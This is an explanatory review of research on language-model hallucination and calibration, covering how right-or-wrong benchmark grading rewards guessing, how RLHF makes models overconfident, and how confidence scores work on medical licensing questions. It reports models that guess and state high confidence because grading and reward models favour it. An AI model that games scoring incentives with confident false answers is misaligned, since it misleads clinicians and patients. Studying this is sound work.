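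Such a program can avoid errors despite the bound because its $\delta$ is large. Real text about someone's birthday usually gives a date. A model that always replies "I don't know" puts all its probability on a sentence that people rarely write, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. A language model can therefore avoid errors on unknown facts only by departing from the distribution of its training text. Pretraining discourages this departure, but post-training need not, and OpenAI's GPT-4 became less calibrated during post-training.

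Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and offer what they call a proof that hallucination is inevitable. They imagine a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. They define the true answer to each question to be different from the output of the model with the same number, so every model is wrong about at least one question.

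Mohsin and colleagues' proof does not contradict Kalai and colleagues, because the two groups define hallucination differently. Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the true answer, which would include "I don't know". They also prove that any model will be wrong infinitely often about whether computer programs eventually stop, but that proof covers only models that answer yes or no. Together, these results show that no model can answer every question correctly. For a hospital, this is much weaker than showing that every model must give false answers, because a hospital can tolerate a model that declines some questions. Their theorem also relies on a "truth" constructed to defeat the models, so it does not show how often a model would be wrong about real drugs.

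### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

DeepSeek-V3 guessed three times despite having the option to decline, which is puzzling if post-training can teach a model to do so. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any answer that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, which is also why students graded this way answer every question.

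Suppose two models take a test of 100 medical questions and each can reliably answer 60 of them. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and judging by the instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

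This part of the theory has less support than the mathematics. The paper shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it does not compare hallucinations between models trained under each kind of grading. The argument also depends on how closely developers' training rewards resemble the public benchmarks. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, is more cautious, saying that hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation methods and that evaluations do not directly cause them.

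### The penalty that makes declining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose $L$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is above zero when $p>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, one sets $L/(1+L)=t$, which gives

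$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3 points (0.75/0.25), and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. The September 2025 text mistakenly gives 2 points for the 0.75 threshold, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests how open models respond to such rules, notes the misprint and uses 3.

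In the example of 100 questions, a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer would leave the cautious model at 60 and cut the guessing model from 70 to 40. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model would score −20.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a smaller scale. At its threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so the expected score is $p-0.85$.

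Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. With a stated threshold, developers need not agree on one, and a single model could in principle do best at every threshold. Such a model may be hard to train. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt that failed, apparently because thresholds chosen at random from the whole range made the training signal too noisy.

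A score of 0 for declining also does not count the harm that declining can cause in medicine, which the omissions in the NOHARM benchmark showed. A model that declined whenever it was unsure could avoid false statements and still leave a patient without a necessary test.

A penalty also works only if the model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out about its own rule. A model that acts as though it were 80% sure but is right only half the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of one point per question.

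Some models appear to have a usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o could decline questions and was given no confidence threshold for doing so. Across 1,000 trials, it declined more often when a measure of its internal confidence was low. This measure predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the alternatives, including question difficulty. A model that guesses may therefore have such a signal but lack the incentive to act on it.

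### A benchmark with a penalty

At least one prominent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work at the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, cite Kalai and colleagues as a reason for the penalty. The benchmark has 6,000 questions with short factual answers in six fields, including health. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses 1 point and the implied confidence threshold for answering is 0.5.

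Only three of the 36 models initially tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus would have ranked below GPT-5 on accuracy alone, at 36%, but it had the best score, 4.8, because it guessed less.

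Scores have since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Most of the gain therefore comes from greater knowledge. On the questions it doesn't get right, Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 do so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate on the leaderboard.

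Fable 5.2's score depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. If it gave the same answers under a penalty of 3, its score would fall from 67 to about 43. Under a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.9, it would score about −29, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Fable 5.2 might well decline more often if the prompt stated a penalty of 9, but the benchmark doesn't test this because its prompt asks for confidence without specifying a numerical level.

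AA-Omniscience adopts only part of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. They doubt that new hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, and they want stated confidence thresholds in established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB, in which work containing a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. This is stricter than usual, but such work still scores no lower than a blank submission.

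### Medical errors that are not missing facts

Medicine is a hard case for the theory because many wrong medical answers do not seem to come from missing facts. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on medical tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for models with special medical training. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

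The medical models did much worse than the general models, which is weak evidence against the theory that missing facts are the main problem. Under that theory, one would expect medical training to help, since it shows a model more rare medical facts and repeats them more often. The evidence is weak because the groups differ in more than their training text. Many of the medical models are adapted from older and smaller general models, and a newer model may reason better for reasons unrelated to medicine.

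The physicians' finding is a more serious challenge. In one of the paper's examples, a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant may have Lyme disease. The model recommends tetracycline, although amoxicillin is safe and effective in pregnancy. Textbooks repeat that doctors are reluctant to give tetracyclines to pregnant women, so this fact is not a singleton. The model was very probably trained on it many times and failed to apply it to this patient.

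The tasks probably increased the share of reasoning errors. Models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest diagnoses based on published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians annotated their answers. Each report supplies most of the necessary facts about the patient, so models can go wrong mainly in their reasoning. Questions about rare drug interactions would probably produce a different mix of errors. Kim and colleagues also define hallucination broadly to include any misleading medical content.

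The theory's general bound covers errors of any origin, not only those about arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues list "poor models" as a separate cause of error and give an example that does not involve missing knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kim and colleagues similarly found that asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in medicine. Their results are compatible with the theory as a whole, but they suggest that the singleton rate would poorly predict how often a model errs on clinical cases.

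The singleton rate explains even less about the invented sentences in consultation notes. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because one could compare the output with the document and discard the errors. GPT-4 denied one patient's allergy even though the transcript showed that the patient had just named it.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians and reported that 91.8% had encountered hallucinations and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents presumably skipped questions. Clinicians who have had trouble with AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence that clinicians notice hallucinations than of how often hallucinations occur.

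The cause of an error affects which remedy will work. Retrieval can supply a drug interaction that the training text never mentioned, but it would not have helped much with the tetracycline answer if the model already had the relevant fact. Penalties for wrong answers could in principle reduce both kinds of error, provided the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. Confidence is plausibly low for a birthday, where the probability is spread over hundreds of dates. But a model that has made one bad inference may put nearly all its probability on the wrong drug, and it would then answer even if the confidence threshold for answering were 0.9.

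## GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released with the model in March 2023, plots the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so the model answers with a single letter, and OpenAI could read its confidence directly from the token probabilities.

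The plots count all four options, not only the most probable one, so a question where the model gives A 70%, B 20%, C 7% and D 3% counts as four predictions. OpenAI sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and checked how often the options in each bin were right.

The GPT-4 base model was very well calibrated, but OpenAI concluded that post-training had hurt calibration significantly, which made the model's probabilities less trustworthy. Accuracy hardly changed. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%.

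The GPT-4 report covers one model, but researchers often cite its result as a general law. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, says that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, and cites the report as its evidence. GPT-4's post-training also included more than RLHF, so the plots alone can't show which part made calibration worse.

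### Why pretraining keeps probabilities honest

In pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model gives it a probability $q$. With only two possible answers, the average penalty is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest at $q=p$, so the pretraining penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its average penalty is 0.696, and it could reduce the penalty to 0.673 just by lowering its confidence to 60%.

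They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments a model can easily learn, much as Kalai and colleagues expect it to remove simple miscalibration, but they do not prove that it finds every adjustment that would reduce the penalty.

### What a preference score does to them

RLHF replaces this penalty with a different goal. The developers maximise the average score from the reward model, minus a charge for moving away from the model they started with:

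$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the old probability of response $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new one, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how expensive it is to move. Setting the derivative to zero, with the new probabilities adding up to 1, gives a standard result:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Whether a response is true affects its new probability only if it affects the reward.

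Suppose a calibrated model gives one diagnosis a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%. The reward model scores the first diagnosis 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the first diagnosis by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39. The odds rise from 0.70 to 0.30 to 5.17 to 0.30, which is a probability of 94.5%. Training doesn't affect which diagnosis is correct, so the first is still right in 70 of 100 such cases.

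The example assumes that there are only two answers and that training reaches the optimum, which may not happen in practice, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes that the reward model scores the likelier diagnosis higher by the same margin whether or not it is right, and the overconfidence depends on this assumption. If the reward model instead scored the right diagnosis higher by that margin, training would raise the second diagnosis from 30% to 76% in the 30 cases where it is right. The model would then give the right diagnosis the higher probability in every case, and its confidence would be too low. RLHF makes a model overconfident when the reward favours an answer for reasons other than its truth, perhaps because the people who compared responses found it more familiar.

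Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't fix its calibration. Suppose a model can get at most 70% of a group of two-choice questions right, and earns 1 point for each right answer. If it gives the more likely answer 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time, it averages 0.58 points per question (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the more likely answer, it averages 0.70. Training for points therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, though it is right only 70% of the time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, say that training on right-or-wrong rewards degrades calibration and that RLHF frequently skews token probabilities.

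The same narrowing appears in tasks where all answers are equally correct. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may output 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. They also report that when models are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time, they can repeat the figure, but their token probabilities for heads and tails don't match it.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

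The reward can depend on how sure an answer sounds as well as on what it says. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models used in RLHF favour responses with high confidence scores regardless of their quality. A model trained on such rewards can learn to state high confidence whether or not its answer is right.

Leng and colleagues compared versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B from before and after RLHF on three sets of questions, using the models' stated confidence. Their results suggest that RLHF raised this confidence slightly. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. On that assumption, RLHF raised average stated confidence by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in all six comparisons when the models answered directly.

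The models' average confidence was already 93% to 98% after supervised training alone, so RLHF had little room to raise it. Calibration didn't always get worse, because RLHF sometimes improved accuracy by more than it raised confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.208 to 0.173.

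### Calibration of meanings, and which stage breaks it

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in whole sentences rather than single letters. They asked each question 50 times and had another model reduce every response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. The confidence score was the share of responses that gave the most common answer, a form of sample agreement. They ran more than 650 of these experiments on models of very different sizes from four families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

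Nearly all the base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and these were usually overconfident.

The good calibration of base models needs explaining, because pretraining scores the prediction of each token, not the meaning of the whole answer. To lower its overall chance of answering "Paris", for example, in any phrasing, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Among the Qwen2.5 base models they tested, calibration was better where the add-on predicted well.

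The explanation also implies that calibration should fail when a model writes out its reasoning first, because its answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. This happened in mathematics, where base models became underconfident. On simple word problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 responses was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the simple problems and overconfident on harder ones. None of these questions were medical, but a hospital still can't count on a reasoning model being calibrated, even if post-training did no harm.

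To find out which stage of post-training worsens calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, and the second was also trained on examples of instructions and good responses, using the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. The third was further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

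This is better evidence than the GPT-4 plots that training on preferences is responsible, because it separates the training stages. However, it covers only one family of small models, and DPO is not identical to RLHF, although the two are closely related in theory because DPO is derived from the same formula for the optimum.

### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

People normally use post-trained models through a chat format, with markers separating the user's messages from the model's. The format might itself cause some of the overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this on six open models with MMLU questions, running each post-trained model with and without the chat format. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities.

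| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no chat format | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
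| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220. Post-training accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase, and the chat format accounts for the rest. Every model became more accurate and less calibrated, as in the usual reading of the GPT-4 result, but ECE rose by only about 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and by about 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. Knowing that a model was post-trained is therefore little help in judging how far off its probabilities are.

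Fifteen of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues publish are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most of the figures come from only 285 questions. On a sample that small, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than the table suggests, and small differences between rows mean little. Most of the increases in ECE after post-training are too large to be explained by chance.

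The team then asked post-trained models how likely a given answer was to be right, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier response or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points on MMLU, depending on how the team elicited confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, at 8 to 22 points. One would expect the opposite if the models were mainly trying to please the user.

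Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence, as a simple remedy. This lowered ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But they tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence for every answer would have improved the score. The models were overconfident either way. Their confidence in the four options, only one of which could be right, totaled 198% to 315% when the options were presented as their own answers and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

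The remedy also helped on questions without listed options, though usually less. Whether it helps people find errors is less clear, because the researchers generally found no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

### GPT-4 on medical licensing questions

The best-known medical result for GPT-4 seems at first to contradict OpenAI's plots. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on 2,549 official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The paper measured each model's confidence as the token probability of the answer letter it chose. Where GPT-4's confidence averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

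Nori and colleagues appear to have used the released, post-trained GPT-4. They worked at Microsoft and OpenAI and had access to the base model, but they call that model "GPT-4-base" and report only its accuracy.

The two results are compatible because they compare GPT-4 with different models. OpenAI found it less calibrated than its base model, while Nori and colleagues found it more calibrated than its predecessor. The studies also measured calibration differently, since Nori and colleagues used only the confidence in the chosen option and OpenAI used the confidence in all four. The quoted figure describes a single bin, and GPT-4 was somewhat overconfident even there. About seven of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.96 were wrong, when a doctor would expect four.

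Much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes from its greater medical knowledge. GPT-4 answered about 87% of the questions correctly when the prompt included five examples, so even with 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 13 points. GPT-3.5 answered about 54% correctly, so its gap could have reached 46 points. GPT-4 could have been more overconfident on harder questions.

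Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve as models get larger, but later experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues offer little support for this. Among base models that answered directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Among overconfident configurations, they found little correlation beyond the limit that accuracy places on how large the error can be. A newer model that scores higher on medical exams will probably have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on those exams, but its confidence may still be miscalibrated on cases that are difficult for it.

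Nori and colleagues found that the base model generally scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the released model on medical questions, whereas OpenAI had found that post-training hardly affected exam scores. On a four-option set of American licensing-style questions, with five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 86.1% and the released model 81.4%. Post-training may therefore have reduced GPT-4's medical accuracy somewhat, as well as its calibration, although the released model did slightly better on the professional medicine questions in MMLU.

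The exam questions were from 2023, and each had a single letter as its answer. Nori and colleagues could not measure calibration for long answers, which a doctor would normally want from a model. Later medical tests of token probabilities use other models and question sets.

### Repairs after training

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score $z_i$ for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $\tau$, before converting them:

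$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Researchers choose the $\tau$ that best fits a set of questions with known answers. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

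The earlier example of two diagnoses shows how that could happen. The table applies the same reward gap and $\beta$ to three starting probabilities, then applies a temperature of 2.5.

| Probability before RLHF (calibrated) | After RLHF | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 69% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 76% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 84% |

Temperature scaling removes most of the error, but the first two probabilities remain too high and the last is now too low. Restoring 70% exactly would take a temperature of about 3.4, and restoring 90% would take about 1.9. A single temperature would undo RLHF completely only if the training had sharpened all the probabilities in the same proportion, which could happen, for example, if the reward gap were larger where the model was already more confident.

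The best temperature therefore depends on the mix of questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not transfer to another, which is less encouraging than the earlier result with one temperature for everything. A hospital that fitted a temperature on exam questions would have to recheck it on questions from its own wards, using known correct answers.

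In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the base model as a guide, so they don't need correct answers. Their method, first called Dual-Align and later DiCal, runs the base and post-trained models on the same questions. When both choose the same answer, their internal calculations are also largely similar, and the post-trained model is just more confident. The method picks a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence back towards the base model's.

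Copying the base model's confidence makes no sense when the two versions disagree, because that confidence belongs to a different answer. In these cases, the two versions' calculations diverge sharply at one of the model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes the text. From that layer on, the method compares how evenly each version builds up support for its answer, and favours a temperature that makes the two patterns more alike. It weights the two aims separately for each question but still produces one temperature for the whole model.

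On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.108 to 0.029, while temperature scaling with correct answers reached 0.015. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.024 and 0.023. Other sizes of Qwen2.5 did less well. The 7B and 32B versions still had an ECE of about 0.09 after the repair, and the 32B version had started at only 0.113. The repair also requires the base model, which developers of closed models seldom release, so a hospital that uses a closed model through a vendor could not apply it.

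Other repairs change the model itself. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds a training stage after RLHF or DPO, because in practice people often have only the finished model. This stage combines two penalties, one for understanding the questions and one for calibration error. A critical level of accuracy separates a "calibratable" regime, in which a model can reach good calibration without losing performance, from a "non-calibratable" one. Raising a model's accuracy past that level may mean accepting some miscalibration.

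Jin and colleagues also retrain the model, but they reward it for spreading its probabilities more widely on a separate set of questions, whose answers they don't need. They require the model to keep fitting the correct answers in its training set so that it doesn't become uselessly vague. They report particularly clear gains on types of question absent from the training. However, they chose four models that were notably overconfident, and a method that always pushes towards lower confidence would be wrong for the underconfident reasoning models in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues.

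Temperature scaling, whether or not it is fitted using correct answers, mostly fixes calibration rather than ranking, so it can do little to help a hospital decide which answers to check. With two options per question, it leaves the AUROC unchanged. With four, it can change how answers to different questions rank, because the rescaled confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. But the method has only one number to adjust, so it can't pick out the errors.

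Even a fix made during training can improve calibration without making a model's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues changed how RLHF calculates the reward, and for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA this cut the ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, bringing the model's stated confidence far closer to its accuracy. The AUROC only rose from 0.582 to 0.584, which is still only slightly better than chance.

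Retraining on the subject matter has a better chance of improving the ranking. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning with domain knowledge greatly reduced overconfidence on wrong answers and slightly raised confidence on right ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart by confidence. Doing this for a medical model would require a large set of questions with reliable answers and access to the model's internal numbers.

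## Asking a model how sure it is of a medical answer

Most of these repairs require access to the model's internals or a set of questions with known answers. A doctor can instead ask the model how sure it is. The number it gives is useful only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

### Nine models on licensing questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, with no further comment. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, so both scores described the same answer.

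All nine models were overconfident. Their typical ratings ranged from 90 to 100, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. The table shows how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
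| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

In every model, token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and stated confidence was sometimes close to useless. For GPT-3.5, the best cut-off for stated confidence was 98, but 95% of the model's right answers and 91% of its wrong ones were above it.

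The published rates imply that GPT-4o would make about 110 errors in 1,000 answers. If staff reviewed every answer below the best cut-off for token probability, they would read about 283 answers and find 96 of the errors. If they used the model's stated confidence instead, they would read about 384 answers and find 81. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to test them, which makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

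Token probabilities that ranked answers well could still be unreliable as percentages. Gemma 2 9B's had an AUROC of 0.74 but a Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every answer. Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence scored 0.42, barely better than the 0.435 from assigning 100% to every answer. GPT-4o was much better calibrated, with Brier scores of 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence.

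Token probability also ranked answers better on exam questions from India, China, Taiwan and France. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because these small models were trained on little Chinese text. Changes to the prompt, such as telling the model it was a medical expert, made little difference.

### Why an earlier study favoured stated confidence

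Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Because RLHF can distort token probabilities, they looked for other ways to get a confidence score from five models trained with it, and concluded that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE. They tested the models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

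Most of the companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with how often repeated replies agreed. The table gives their results on the trivia questions. The stated confidence comes from the simplest prompt, which asked for one guess and its probability.

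| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated | AUC, ten samples | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

The AUC here is the average accuracy of the answers kept as one starts with the most confident and gradually adds the rest. Unlike the AUROC, it rises with the model's accuracy as well as with how well confidence ranks the answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE for all five models but the worse AUC for three of them.

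The best prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each. On the science questions, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses cut its ECE to 0.065, from 0.256 with ten samples, but raised its AUC only from 0.752 to 0.763. These prompts therefore mostly improved calibration, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues' main result concerns discrimination. Their calibration results partly agree with those of Tian and colleagues, since some of the larger models they tested had a lower calibration error with stated confidence.

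Ten samples are also too few to rank very confident answers. An answer with a probability of 97% will come up in all ten samples about 74% of the time, so it will usually look the same as one with a probability of 99.9%. In the medical study, GPT-4o's best cut-off for token probability rounded to 100%, so much of the useful information lay in differences that ten samples would miss. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5, but this didn't meaningfully improve its calibration.

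Some of the conflict remains, because stated confidence had the higher AUC for four of the five models on the questions about misconceptions. For GPT-4 the difference was large (0.622 against 0.462). This may be because a model that has learned a popular myth repeats it in every sample but states lower confidence in it when asked. GPT-4 did state much lower confidence on these questions. Differences in accuracy could also explain part of the gap, because the two methods didn't always score the same answer.

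The results also depend on which prompt precedes the answer when researchers measure its token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on Tian and colleagues' three question sets and part of MMLU. It kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt, so a hospital that set a cut-off under one prompt could not use it under the other.

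This probably does not explain the medical result. Bentegeac and colleagues measured token probabilities with the same prompt that produced the answers. When Kim and Kang had models choose from listed options, changing the prompt never changed which score had the higher AUROC.

Kim and Kang's experiments also suggest that the calibration advantage Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence does not always hold. With the same one-guess prompt, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.31 for token probability. Kim and Kang mainly tested small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Tian and colleagues mostly tested large commercial ones.

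### Newer models

Recent commercial models appear much better calibrated when asked how confident they are. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, with a confidence rating requested after each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.060) and GPT-5 (0.063) and highest for GPT-4o (0.127), though it varied about threefold between specialties.

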